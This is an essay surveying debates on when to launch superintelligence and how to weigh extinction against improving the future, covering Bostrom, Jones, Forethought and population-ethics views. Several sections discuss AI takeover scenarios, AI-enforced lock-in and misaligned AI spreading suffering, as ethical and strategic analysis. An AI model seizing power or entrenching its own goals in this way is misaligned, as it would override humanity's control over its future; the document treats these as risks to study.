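A healthy 20-year-old can wait 15 years for safer AI, but an 85-year-old would probably die first. Someone whose life is miserable also has less to lose if the launch goes wrong. Policies that give extra weight to the worst off would therefore tend to favour an earlier launch.

Bostrom considers an exception, which he calls the "full cup" view, on which dying before about 70 is bad but living far beyond 70 adds little. On this view, the old have already had most of what life can offer, while a failed launch of superintelligence could deprive the young of it, so waiting considerably longer would be better. Bostrom suspects that people find the view attractive because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most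 one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study suggests that very old people value living longer, but it doesn't show that they would risk everyone else's lives to do so.

### More money or more years

Before estimating how much to spend on AI safety, Jones asked in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) how much danger people should accept in return for growth. He values a year of American life at $250,000, about six times what an average American consumes in a year. He supposes that AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but brings a 1 per cent annual chance of extinction. The ratio of growth to risk is therefore ten, so running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten years of consumption.

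As people get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable to them and extra consumption becomes less valuable. How quickly this happens depends on how risk-averse they are, which Jones measures in the same way as Growiec and Prettner. If their risk aversion is 1 (logarithmic utility), it would be best to run the AI for 40 years. Consumption would rise 55-fold, with a one in three chance that everyone died. If their risk aversion is 2, it would be best to stop after 4.5 years, with consumption up by 57 per cent and a total risk of 4 per cent. If the annual risk is 2 per cent, it would be best not to start at either level of risk aversion. Jones says he made up these annual risks to illustrate the trade-off.

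In his second model, the danger comes all at once, and AI may halve the death rate as well as speed up growth. The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

For more cautious people, infinite wealth is hardly worth more risk than rapid growth, because there is a limit to how much good consumption can do them. Longer life has no such limit in this model. Cutting the chance of dying from cancer offsets the chance of dying from AI directly, so even very cautious people would accept about a one in four risk. (In a 2025 talk, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones gave the limit without medical progress as "2% or less" for risk aversion of 2 or 3, but the paper's figure for 2 is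 4.9 per cent.)

The case for accepting risk from AI therefore depends much more on its medical benefits than on the wealth it creates. Someone who expects AI to make the world rich without making people live much longer should accept only a small risk, unless their utility is close to logarithmic in consumption.

Jones also finds that caring more about future generations doesn't always favour caution. If AI only raises consumption, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable existential risk, towards zero in the extreme case. But if AI would also permanently halve the death rate, a planner who hardly discounts the future would accept a risk of about 90 per cent, because all later generations would benefit. This result assumes that the only choice is between AI now and no AI. Jones says that his models leave out the option of waiting until AI is safer, which could give future generations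 both safety and long lives.

### Whose wishes count

Bostrom's calculations leave out everyone who might be born in the future. They also leave out what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds, the possibility that we live in a simulation, and what aliens might do. He says the results do not by themselves support any particular policy, and he lists many ways a pause could go wrong, such as pushing research into secret military projects or becoming a permanent ban.

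The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks these qualifications are not enough. In *Full speed ahead!*, he accuses Bostrom of making a reckless case for speed while leaving himself room to say that he was only exploring one moral view. He argues that if existential risk is as urgent as Bostrom has long claimed, Bostrom needs to justify publishing this analysis before the impersonal one. Häggström also doubts that most people want what the model maximises. He expects they would find it absurd to be asked what chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to give informed consent before anyone builds superintelligence.

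Jan Kulveit made similar points in a comment on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, writing that people want their children to have happy lives and don't want the world to end. He also objected that the surgery comparison has a planner decide on the operation and ignores the patient's own preferences. Bostrom replied that patients make the final decision but can still use an analysis of the odds. He added that people also love their parents, and that concern for parents favours speed. He agreed that a wish for humanity to continue belongs in a different analysis, which he had not done.

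The reply about patients works for one person choosing surgery, but launching the AI would impose the risk on everyone, including people who had refused it. Concern for parents also doesn't balance the wish for humanity to continue, since nobody has an opposing wish for humanity to end.

Another commenter calculated how much a modest concern for future generations would matter. Suppose the risk of extinction starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. In Bostrom's basic model, launching after eight months gives people a life expectancy of about 1,120 years. If they would give up a tenth of that for the sake of future generations, they could wait 11 years and still expect to live for about 1,000. The risk at launch would then be 6 per cent instead of 19. The same sacrifice allows a delay of at least four years for every combination of starting risk and rate of decline in Bostrom's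 table. The case for haste is therefore fragile, because someone needs to care only a little about humanity's survival, compared with their own, to prefer a much safer launch.

As a test, the same commenter pointed out that, for a purely self-interested person, a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies is no worse than a lottery that kills 97 per cent of people for certain and gives the rest very long lives. Most people would find the lottery monstrous, even though humanity would survive it. Bostrom answered that deliberately killing people may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that the lottery produces a more unequal outcome. Both replies are reasonable, but they depend on values that the life-expectancy model leaves out. Jones's models also treat the two cases as equivalent, though he acknowledges that many people see a difference.

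### Choices the models leave out

Several commenters thought Bostrom had made the alternatives to superintelligence look too bleak. Medical research, perhaps helped by specialised AI, might slow ageing without risking everyone's life. Cryonics, which preserves people at very low temperatures after death in the hope of reviving them, might let some of those who die during a delay benefit from superintelligence later. Bostrom agreed that progress in either field would make a longer wait worthwhile, but said that research on ageing had moved slowly and that very few people sign up for cryonics. He also thought AI might speed up medicine before it became generally superintelligent, which would be another reason to pause late rather than early. His model covers a sudden fall in deaths from ageing, which could change the best date by decades, but includes no estimate of how likely such a fall is.

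Bostrom's model also leaves out the possibility that a few powerful people control superintelligence and treat everyone else cruelly. The worst outcome in the model is death, but 1,400 years of servitude could be far worse. A less extreme worry is that only the rich would get the treatments. If 3,000 billionaires lived for 1,400 years and nobody else gained anything, average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours, which would justify hardly any risk.

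### A longer life as a reason for caution

People alive today also have a personal stake in the distant future if they might live very long lives. In *Prudential Longtermism*, Gustafsson and Kosonen discuss the conditions under which someone's own expected wellbeing depends mainly on what happens more than a century from now. If it does, person-affecting views might lead to longtermism without counting anyone not yet born.

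If medicine stopped ageing and people kept the death rate of Americans aged 30, about 0.13 per cent a year, they would live for 770 years on average. About 94 of those years would fall within the next century and about 676 after it. Without such medicine, the person in the example has 50 years left. If *q* is the probability that anti-ageing medicine will work for this person, the later years outweigh the earlier ones when

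*676q > 94q + 50(1 − q)*

This is true if *q* is above about 8 per cent, so the distant future can matter most to people who think they will probably die at a normal age.

Gustafsson and Kosonen also define a strong version, in which the later years outweigh the earlier ones by at least 10,000 to one. Anti-ageing medicine alone could achieve this only if the annual chance of death fell to about one in a million. Uploading, which means scanning a brain and running a simulation of it on a computer, might allow a much longer life. But it would benefit the original person only if the simulation were conscious and had whatever connection to that person matters in survival. If direct psychological links such as memories matter, the benefit could fade as the simulation forgets its earlier life. If a continuous chain of such links is enough, the benefit could last as long as the computer runs.

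People can put off most of their plans for the year 2800, but not efforts to reduce the risk of extinction. The life expectancy of 770 years ignores that risk, and adding a 20 per cent chance of extinction per century would reduce it to about 280 years. People who might live for centuries would lose most of their remaining years to such a continuing risk, unlike people with ordinary lifespans.

A successful launch is less rewarding under the continuing-risk forecast, because the same 20 per cent risk per century would reduce Bostrom's estimate of 1,400 years of life to about 340. That is still more than eight times the 40 years people have now, so the choice between launching now and never launching would hardly change. But living people would have much more reason to care whether AI kept the world safe afterwards.

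### Speed, safety or both

Comparing deaths gives a rough trade-off between speed and safety for people alive today. About 62 million people die during a year's delay, and one percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths. If launching the AI has an 80 per cent chance of success, about 50 million of the people who die during the delay would otherwise have lived very long lives. Waiting a year is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points. Lowering the risk by one point justifies a delay of roughly a year and a half, compared with more than 10 million years in Bostrom's impersonal argument of 2003.

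If safety work cuts the risk by a tenth each year, people alive today do better by waiting while the risk is above about 7 per cent and launching once it is below that. Another year would remove two percentage points from a 20 per cent risk, which is enough to justify a delay, but only a tenth of a point from a 1 per cent risk, which is not. Two people who care equally about the living and have the same hopes for medicine can therefore support opposite policies if they estimate the risk differently.

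Safety work that doesn't delay AI benefits people alive today as well as future generations. If people who survive the arrival of superintelligence would live for 1,400 years, removing one percentage point of risk adds 14 years to everyone's life expectancy, compared with less than five months if they would live for 40. Longer lives also make bed nets more valuable, because a child saved from malaria today could live to benefit from superintelligence. The value of AI safety relative to bed nets therefore rises less than 35-fold.

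Even a donor who wants AI sooner may have little reason to fund faster development, because companies already have strong commercial reasons to develop AI quickly. They have much weaker commercial reasons to reduce dangers that fall mostly on other people. The donor might therefore give to safety research while still opposing a long moratorium, and might especially favor research that developers could use during a short pause just before release.

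The case for speed depends more heavily on the forecast than the case for safety does. AI would have to extend life a great deal, do so within the lifetimes of people alive now, and its benefits would have to be widely shared. In Bostrom's basic model, with risk falling by a tenth each year, the risk threshold for launching drops from 19 per cent to about 6 per cent if AI spreads gradually and adds perhaps 20 years to the average life. If the long future could be terrible, living longer might leave people worse off, and they would have more reason to care about who controls AI than about how soon it arrives.

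## The case for improving the future as well as ensuring survival

The two-outcome forecast treats every future in which humanity survives as roughly equally good. If those futures range from barely worth having to wonderful, people who care about the long term could also help by making the better ones more likely. *Beyond Existential Risk*, published by the research organisation Forethought, argues that this can rival reducing existential risk, and that aiming only at survival could sometimes do harm.

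### Safer but worse

An action's total effect is its existential impact, *(P′ − P) × K*, which is the benefit of a safer future, plus its trajectory impact, *P′ × (K′ − K)*, which is the benefit of a better one. In Forethought's main example, small terrorist groups have weapons that could kill everyone, and governments are considering a strong world government. It would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero. But it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and permanently increase control over citizens, making the future 5 per cent less valuable. If the future is otherwise worth 100 units, the effect is

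*(1 − 0.99) × 100 + 1 × (95 − 100) = 1 − 5 = −4*

Expected value falls from 99 units to 95, yet Bostrom's Maxipok rule favours the world government because it makes catastrophe less likely.

The answer would be different if the danger returned every century. Suppose the terrorists posed a 1 per cent risk in each century and all other threats posed 0.1 per cent. In Thorstad's Simple Model, the future would be worth about 90 centuries without the world government and 999 with it, so the gain would far exceed the 5 per cent loss of value. The example works only if the danger is brief, as it is in the two-outcome forecast.

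Forethought's *Better Futures* illustrates how much room for improvement there could be. Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving, but would then get a future only 10 per cent as good as the best feasible one. Removing all the risk would add 2 per cent of the best future's value (20 per cent of 10 per cent). Making the surviving future as good as possible would add 72 per cent, or 36 times as much. Raising its value from 10 to 12.5 per cent would do as much good as removing all the risk. The numbers are hypothetical and leave out futures worse than nothing, an omission meant to keep the argument focused, according to *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*.

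A donor can fund only part of the solution to either problem. On these numbers, a donor should prefer work on survival only if a dollar solves more than 36 times as large a share of that problem as it would of the problem of improving the future.

### Why there might be only two outcomes

Maxipok would be justified if what Forethought calls **Dichotomy** were true. Dichotomy is the claim that nearly all possible futures fall into two clusters, one with little or no value and one with very high value, and that no action can produce a future outside them. If futures within each cluster also differ little in value, the only way to do much good is to move probability from the bad cluster to the good one.

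One argument for Dichotomy is that decent civilisations might keep improving. Bostrom has suggested that many of them would approach the best possible path over time, so a civilisation good enough to achieve 1 per cent of the possible value might go on to achieve 90 per cent. Growing wealth could help. Suppose people's preferences have the form

*U = f(x) + g(y)*

where *x* is what they spend on themselves and *y* is what they spend on moral aims. If *f* levels off but *g* keeps rising steadily, people with a galaxy's worth of resources will spend almost everything on moral aims, even if they care about them only slightly.

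Forethought replies that some selfish wishes may never level off, such as the wish to live as long as possible or to collect star systems. Moral aims can also be mistaken. For example, people might fill the galaxy with temples to their god. An immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. This is a strong reply to the view that convergence is almost certain, though some convergence is still plausible. In Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), an online discussion, one participant suggested that people would come to condemn today's treatment of animals once hardly anyone ate them.

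Another argument is that value has an upper limit. Forethought describes a "common-sense utopia" of 100 billion happy and free people at any time, with no war and the Earth restored to a natural paradise. Many people would say this has a large share of the value any future could have. In Tremlett's symposium, MacAskill considered swapping a similar utopia for a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of a utopia 20 times the size. On the total view, the gamble is better because it has twice the expected value, but MacAskill found this hard to accept. If his doubt is justified, most civilisations that survive and do reasonably well might come close to the limit.

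The limit would have to be low enough for most surviving civilisations to approach it, but high enough that the world today is far below it. Forethought also points out that the value of what we do now would then depend on how many happy beings exist at other times and places, including in ancient societies and on other planets. If there are very many, humanity's whole future would be a small addition to the total, and each gain in happiness would add about as much value as the last. Someone who believes in the limit would then act much like someone who doesn't. And even if happiness has an upper limit, suffering may not, so bad futures could still differ greatly from one another.

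The last argument is that the best use of resources might be vastly better than nearly every other. For example, if only pleasure has value, some arrangement of matter must produce the most pleasure per unit of energy. A civilisation that filled space with that arrangement might create thousands of times as much value as one that filled space with ordinary happy lives.

The evidence for such large differences is mixed. In one survey, more than half of respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness and loudness rise only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and pleasure may do the same. Forethought asks readers to choose between ten years as good as their best moments and three days of the best possible experience followed by nearly ten years of neutral life. Anyone who chooses the ten years seems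 to think that the best possible experience is less than about 1,000 times as good as the best they have known. However, people may be unable to imagine the best possible experience, since humans didn't evolve to be happy. Forethought remains undecided about whether the differences are that large.

### Divided resources and divided opinions

Even if the best uses of resources are thousands of times better than the rest, different groups could control different parts of space. If people who want to create the best things hold a third of the resources, the future would have about a third of its possible value. If humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving to reach this future, raising that chance by one percentage point would add about a third of a point of expected value, whereas raising the group's share by one point would add 0.8 points. The same objection applies to convergence, because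 some groups might never converge.

Forethought's other general objection is that nobody knows whether Dichotomy is true. Someone who gives it a 50 per cent chance should still expect work on better futures to have half the value it would have if Dichotomy were certainly false. A defender could answer that much more is at stake if Dichotomy is true, so it should count for more than its probability suggests. This answer requires a way to compare value between moral theories, and philosophers do not agree on one. Some methods also lead to absurd results. If a theory on which the best things are 1,000 times better outweighs a more likely one on which they are ten times better, then a theory on which they are 100,000 times better may outweigh both, and so on without end.

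These objections seem enough to reject Maxipok as a strict rule, but they don't show that work on better futures deserves more money. That also depends on whether improvements can last and whether anyone knows how to make them.

### Whether improvements would last

Extinction is permanent, but governments and moral values change. Mogensen therefore asked in Tremlett's symposium whether the case for improving the future depends on expecting "lock-in" soon, where civilisation enters a state it is extremely unlikely ever to leave.

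Forethought thinks advanced AI could cause this in two main ways. An AI told to enforce a constitution could make exact copies of itself, store them in many places and check them against the original, so its goals would not drift as those of human institutions do. AI could also make it possible to settle space, where the vast distances between stars might let settlers defend a star system against a much stronger attacker. Whoever claimed a system first could then keep it indefinitely. Even short-lived events might matter. For example, a dictator who held power for ten years could use that time to secure another 20, develop advanced AI during those years, and then rule for ever.

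Governments could prepare for lock-in by temporarily banning claims on resources in space, requiring treaties on the rights of digital beings to be renewed regularly, or slowing the development of AI so that people have longer to think. They could also prevent any one country or company from dominating the institutions that govern AI.

MacAskill told the symposium that lock-in this century is quite a bit more likely than extinction. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction is at least as likely. Neither gave a calculation. But anyone who expects aligned AI to keep the world safe for thousands of centuries already believes that something set up soon can last that long. It would be odd to accept this about safety but deny it about laws, values or the distribution of power. The two-outcome forecast therefore supports one part of the case for better futures, the possibility of lock-in, even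 though it assumes that every future in which humanity survives is good.

The continuing-risk forecast implies a shorter future, which lowers the value of survival and of lasting improvements by the same proportion. The gradual-change forecast does more to weaken the case for improving the future, because without powerful AI or space settlement, reforms would last only as long as people continued to support them, as has always been the case.

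Even if extinction were the only event with permanent effects, Maxipok would still be wrong. The aim should then be to keep some civilisation going, and an AI that killed all humans could continue civilisation itself. Forethought points out that preventing an AI takeover would therefore no longer be a priority.

### What a takeover would leave behind

Participants in the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025) debated whether extra effort would do more good by reducing the chance of "our" extinction or by making the future better if we survive. "Our" referred to all intelligent life that began on Earth, so a world run by AI could count as survival. Under this definition, most work to prevent an AI takeover counts as improving the future.

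People's estimates depended heavily on how they defined extinction. In Tremlett's symposium, Moorhouse put the chance of extinction this century at much less than 1 per cent, because he could hardly imagine an AI catastrophe that left no AI behind. MacAskill gave a 1 to 5 per cent chance that Earth would pass a point after which intelligent life was bound to die out. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a halt to AI development, put the risk at about 90 per cent if development isn't halted. He expects AI to destroy all biological life and doesn't think the AI would matter morally.

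MacAskill thinks there is at least an 80 per cent chance that many conscious AIs would exist after a takeover. Another participant doubted this because systems without consciousness might be simpler and more useful. Even if the AIs were conscious, their lives could be good or bad. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that, on a total utilitarian view, work on alignment could plausibly be neutral unless it makes future minds more likely to be conscious.

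Suppose the average human-controlled future is worth 100 units. If a takeover would leave only unconscious machines, reducing takeover risk by one percentage point is worth one unit. If it would leave an AI civilisation worth 60 units, the same reduction is worth 0.4 units. If the AI civilisation would be as valuable as the human-controlled future, the reduction adds nothing to the value of the long-term future, though it still protects people alive today.

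Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* argues that AI systems may have better values than the average person, but that their values are much harder to predict. An AI that seizes power has probably turned out worse than expected, and because the range of possible AI values is so wide, it could be worse than a human dictator. A comment on the piece stresses that the comparison should be with the average human-controlled future, not the best one, and that this average includes futures in which a small group uses AI to seize power.

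An engineered pandemic could destroy more of the long-term future's value than an AI takeover if it killed everyone before AI could survive without people. Mogensen suggested that this may be the main way all intelligent life on Earth could die out. MacAskill thought that another species capable of advanced technology would probably evolve afterwards, though he put the chance no higher than 90 per cent. If he is right, and that species' civilisation would be as good as ours, the pandemic would destroy between 10 and 50 per cent of the long-term value in expectation. Mogensen was more doubtful that anything like human culture would evolve twice.

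Alien civilisations could also reduce the loss from human extinction. Maxime Riché argued that they might eventually use most of the resources humanity would have used. If their futures would be about as good as ours, that could lower the value of preventing extinction by 75 to 90 per cent. MacAskill replied that if people can change how good their own future is, they have no reason to assume it will match the average alien civilisation's.

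### Disasters from which the population may not recover

Improving values and institutions is one alternative to preventing extinction, but there are others. Parfit's comparison of nuclear wars assumed that survivors would rebuild, so only extinction would have a permanent effect. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2023) accept the total view but question this assumption.

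In their model, governments care only about people alive now, and they divide their spending so that an extra dollar does equal good against every danger. A donor who also cares about future people should then look at how long the damage from each danger would last. Alexandrie and Eden measure this with the ratio

*share of all present and future lives lost ÷ share of present lives lost*

For extinction, the ratio is 1. If a disaster kills half the population and the population soon recovers, the ratio is close to zero. If the population instead stays half as large as it would have been, the ratio is also 1, and preventing the disaster is as good a use of the donor's money as preventing extinction.

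Whether the population recovers depends on how many children people have:

- In the **Malthusian model**, natural resources limit the population. Survivors have more land each, become richer and have more children until numbers recover.
- In the **social determinants model**, people have as many children as social norms lead them to want. A disaster doesn't change those norms, so the loss is permanent.
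- In the **Barro-Becker model**, survivors are richer, which encourages them to have children, but they also earn higher wages, so taking time off to raise a child costs them more. With standard assumptions, disasters that kill more than about 13 per cent of people lead to an even larger percentage loss in the long run.

A nuclear war could also destroy factories and cities. If it killed half of all people and destroyed half of all capital, each survivor would have as much capital as before. In the Barro-Becker model, survivors would then have as many children as they would have had without the war, so the population would stay half as large.

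Alexandrie and Eden apply this idea to a project that saves people's lives and gives each of them an average share of the world's capital. Saving a life with bed nets costs about $5,000, and the capital costs another $40,000. Spending $100 on the project therefore saves about 0.0022 lives and, in the model, makes every later generation proportionally larger. If 10²⁴ people will live in the future, that adds 275 billion lives, more than 1,000 times Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for pandemic preparedness. But Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for AI safety was 1 trillion, almost four times as many as this project adds, so someone who accepts it would still put AI first.

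Alexandrie and Eden warn against taking the figure literally, since the model would have to hold forever. The calculation is also in tension with itself, because a population as large as 10²⁴ would probably require settlement in space or digital minds, and energy and matter might then limit its size. Populations recover under such limits, and Alexandrie and Eden mention that AI could bring them back. Their challenge is therefore more convincing if AI changes the world gradually, but in that case far fewer people may ever live.

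Governments also don't divide their spending as the model assumes. If they spend far too little on catastrophes, as Shulman and Thornley argue, the cheapest projects may still be available for some dangers but not others. According to a Forum post on a later version of the paper, *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, donors also can't pay to prevent only disasters of one particular size. Pandemic preparedness, for example, makes mild, severe and extinction-level outbreaks all less likely. This makes it harder to show that either extinction or smaller disasters deserve special priority.

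### The case for survival first

Many people in the 2025 debate agreed that improving the future could matter more but doubted that anyone knew how to do it. David Manheim (2025), in *...but is increasing the value of futures tractable?*, argued that researchers know the main sources of existential risk and some ways to reduce them, but that "there is no singular control knob" for the value of the future, and a reform that helps in one possible future could do harm in another. In Tremlett's *Discussion Thread* (2025), Nick Laing asked for an example of a project from 20 years ago that aimed at the long-term future and still matters today. Laing thinks movements such as abolitionism and women's suffrage improved the future mainly by changing laws and norms in their own time.

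Past failures may be a poor guide if AI makes lock-in possible. Tyler John, who advises philanthropists, replied to Manheim that people could build powerful AI agents with stable and well-understood goals, which would shape the future in predictable ways. Manheim answered that alignment researchers already try to give AI such goals, and that powerful agents with simple goals would almost guarantee disaster. This is a good reply to John's example, but it also shows that ensuring survival and improving the future overlap closely, because the researchers who prevent a takeover may also decide what kind of future follows.

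MacAskill's main reason for optimism was that work on AI takeover also looked hopeless when almost nobody did it. There were only a couple of organisations to work for or donate to, and now there are dozens. He also expects governments to spend much more on preventing extinction as the dangers become clearer, because their citizens want to live. Few people care how a future civilisation will use distant stars. This neglect is a reason to fund early research on better futures, but a weaker reason to spend large sums before that research has found something that works.

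Moral disagreement is a further reason to put survival first. Tremlett wrote in his thread that visions of the future that would have seemed fine to him a century ago would probably seem bad to him today. Most moral views, though not all, support preventing extinction, and he knew of no other way to shape the future with such broad support. Ozzie Gooen, another participant, worried about a struggle for control, since capturing 5 per cent more of the universe for utilitarian aims leaves 5 per cent less for everyone else. These objections count more against promoting one's own values than against preventing a dictatorship or giving people more time to decide.

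Several participants wanted to keep options open. Robi Rahman argued that new technologies are most likely to cause extinction soon after people invent them, so it makes sense to focus on survival now and improve the future later. But Rahman also noted that superintelligence might settle civilisation's values during the same period. Another participant doubted that keeping options open would be enough, because people may never consider better futures unless somebody is working out how to reach them.

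Survival preserves the chance to improve the future only if the survivors are able and willing to change course. A world under a permanent dictator has survived but has few options left. This is a reason to delay lock-in as well as prevent extinction. Anyone who expects AI to cause lock-in within decades has little reason to leave the work of improving the future to later generations.

The choice between preventing extinction and improving the future affects some projects much more than others. One participant in Tremlett's symposium found it surprisingly hard to think of what people would do differently, because a more careful transition to superintelligence would serve both aims. They thought a focus on extinction would favour methods for controlling AI systems and protection against asteroids and supervolcanoes, while a focus on better futures would favour work on the rights of digital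 minds. John thinks improving the future matters far more than preventing extinction, because he expects humanity to achieve only about a millionth of the possible value by default. He still spends more of his resources on preventing extinction, partly because he does not want to die in his thirties.

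## Moral views on which preventing extinction is not the main aim

Most people who argue about survival and better futures agree that extra happy lives make the world better. Many others reject this, or accept it but don't think it creates a duty to act. For most of these others, priorities still depend partly on forecasts about AI, though in some ways less, because they never relied on a vast and happy future.

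### Putting suffering first

A suffering-focused view gives much more weight to reducing suffering than to creating happiness. The extreme version is negative utilitarianism, on which one outcome is worse than another whenever it contains more suffering, however much happiness it also contains. Mogensen finds the idea in the work of the philosopher Karl Popper, who thought pleasure could not outweigh pain. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart replied by imagining a weapon that could kill every human instantly and painlessly. A negative utilitarian seems bound to approve of using the weapon, because everyone would suffer at least a little if they lived on.

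Mogensen points out that Smart's argument overlooks other animals, which would still suffer after humans went extinct. Negative utilitarianism therefore implies only that the end of all sentient life would be better, which is about as troubling. He adds that few philosophers now take the theory seriously, but he finds something compelling in Popper's idea that we must respond to suffering in a way that we need not respond to a lack of pleasure.

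Milder versions give happiness some weight, so the priority of preventing extinction depends on the forecast. Suppose suffering counts 100 times as much as an equal amount of happiness. A future is worth having only if suffering makes up less than about 1 per cent of it. The prosperous future in the two-outcome forecast might well meet that condition, and preventing extinction could then come first, as it does on the total view. A future with today's factory farms probably wouldn't meet it. Only someone who gives happiness almost no weight can rank extinction prevention low under every forecast.

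People whose main aim is not preventing extinction commonly work instead on "s-risks", which are risks of suffering on a far larger scale than anything on Earth so far. Suppose an Earth-bound future would contain one unit of suffering, and there is a 10 per cent chance that a civilisation spreads through space and produces a million units. Turning Earth into a paradise would remove one unit, while cutting the chance of the million-unit future from 10 to 9 per cent would reduce expected suffering by 10,000 units.

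Preventing extinction affects this risk in both directions. A pandemic that killed everyone would end humanity's chance of settling space. A pandemic or nuclear war that spared some people might only delay it, and the civilisation they rebuilt could be crueller or more warlike than ours. Suppose humanity would recover from nine in ten such disasters. If *q* is the chance of vast suffering on our present course and *q′* is the chance after a recovery, preventing a disaster lowers the risk of vast suffering only if

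*0.9q′ > q*

The rebuilt civilisation would have to be at least 11 per cent more likely than ours to go terribly wrong. Nobody knows whether it would be, so work on pandemics and nuclear war looks unpromising on these views and may do harm. That is not a reason to make extinction more likely, because nearly everyone else wants humanity to survive, and people who care most about suffering have moral and practical reasons to cooperate with them.

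A hostile AI, by contrast, might settle space itself. It could create huge numbers of minds as tools, run simulations detailed enough to contain suffering beings, or fight other AIs by threatening whatever they value. An aligned AI would try to avoid much of this. But an AI with goals that were almost right could be worse than one with goals unrelated to ours. For example, if designers wanted an AI to create as many happy minds as possible but defined happiness badly, it might fill space with miserable ones.

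Someone who cares mainly about reducing suffering will favor some kinds of AI safety work over others. Research on preventing conflict between AIs looks good by this standard, and so does keeping early systems easy to correct. Trying to give an AI a complete set of human values looks riskier, even if it makes an excellent future more likely.

People disagree about how likely such futures are. In Tremlett's symposium, Tyler John gave s-risks low priority because he expects suffering to be a very small part of what our descendants do with their energy. He was less sure about the extremes, since a universe devoted to pleasure had little appeal for him but one devoted to suffering sounded awful.

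### Making people happy, not making happy people

Many people who aren't suffering-focused accept a related idea called the **asymmetry**. *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term* (Thomas, 2019) describes it as the view that we ought not to create people who would certainly have bad lives, but have no duty to create people who would certainly have good ones. The usual reason is that someone with a wretched life can complain about having been created, whereas nobody exists to complain about missing a happy life.

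This seems to make extinction desirable, because some future people will be miserable, which counts against creating them, and the happiness of all the others counts for nothing. Thomas and Mogensen both reject the inference. In Thomas's example, Adam already exists, and we could create Eve and Cain, whose lives would be good, along with Abel, whose life would be slightly bad. Only Abel would have a complaint. But the good lives of Eve and Cain might justify creating all three without requiring it, much as self-defence can justify an act that isn't obligatory.

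Mogensen reaches a similar conclusion with numbers. The example starts with one person whose life has a value of 5. Adding two people at 1 each is neutral, so it doesn't make things worse. Changing those two lives to −1 and 5 keeps the same people and raises their total, so it seems to be an improvement. The result therefore can't be worse than the starting point, even though it includes a life that isn't worth living.

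But neutral additions can cancel gains as well as losses. Suppose one person has a wellbeing of 5, and adding another person at 5 makes the world neither better nor worse. Changing their wellbeing to 6 and 1 lowers the total and makes the two less equal, so it makes the world worse. The result therefore can't be better than the starting point, even though the first person has gained and the second has a life worth living. Similarly, the good lives that follow survival might cancel out its benefit to people alive today. Saving 8 billion people from extinction would then not make the world better, which is very hard to believe.

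In Tremlett's symposium, Mogensen gave another argument against treating good lives as neutral. In the table, a dash means that the person never exists.

| Outcome | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −2 | – | – |
| B | 5 | – | 2 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 2 | – |
| D | 5 | −2 | 6 | – |

B looks better than A, because it has two good lives in place of a miserable one. B and C seem equally good, because each contains three people, with wellbeing levels of 5, 2 and 2. C and D contain the same people and the same total wellbeing. (Mogensen wrote that D's total is higher, but both are 9, and equality is enough.) So if B is better than A, D must be better than A too. But D only adds a happy person to A, which is supposed to be neutral. Anyone who thinks it is neutral must therefore deny that B is better than A.

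The asymmetry is easier to defend as a claim about what people ought to do, given their options, than as a ranking of outcomes. Mogensen himself finds the first kind of theory much more plausible. One of Thomas's versions compares two options by adding up three things: the effect on people who will exist either way, the difference in welfare between equal numbers of other future people, and the badness of any extra lives that would be bad. When results are uncertain, it uses expected numbers and expected welfare. Extra good lives count for nothing, but replacing badly off future people with different, better-off ones counts as a gain. Counting such replacements matters because almost any large policy eventually changes who is born.

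A rule like this gives great weight to how well future people's lives go, but none to ensuring that those people exist. Suppose 10¹⁴ people will live if humanity survives. Ensuring that they exist adds nothing to the case for preventing extinction, which rests on the 8 billion people alive now. But making their lives 1 per cent better would do as much good as a trillion good lives, or 125 for every person alive today. The independent researcher Michael St Jules likewise argued in the symposium that it seems better to help the vast number of beings who will live if we survive than to ensure that we survive.

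If a 20 per cent risk of extinction returned every century, we could expect only about 40 billion more people, and the same improvement would be worth 400 million lives, a twentieth of the number that extinction would end now. Under the asymmetry, the choice between survival and reform therefore depends on the forecast. The recommendation that changes least with the forecast is to reduce the number and severity of bad future lives, which Thomas says a great many views would support.

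### Deaths, losses and a world without us

These views also differ in how they judge the process of going extinct and the state of being extinct. On **equivalence views**, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves. On **further-loss views**, the absence of humanity is also bad, because it prevents things such as happy lives, art and the completion of science. On **pro-extinctionist views**, a world without humans would be better than one with them, even if the process of going extinct were terrible.

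If a superintelligence used honest arguments to persuade everyone to stop having children, and humanity died out over 120 years, an equivalence theorist would see nothing to regret, provided the last generation didn't suffer. A pro-extinctionist would welcome the outcome. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, who held a further-loss view, called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

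If a misaligned superintelligence killed everyone instead, almost everyone who holds these views would be appalled. Equivalence theorists would consider it the worst possible catastrophe because it would kill the most people. It might also cause a special kind of despair, because people who knew that humanity was ending could not hope, as people in ordinary disasters can, that their children, their country or their work would outlast them. If death came instantly and without warning, the verdict would depend on whether death harms the person who dies. Most people think it does, though the ancient philosopher Epicurus disagreed.

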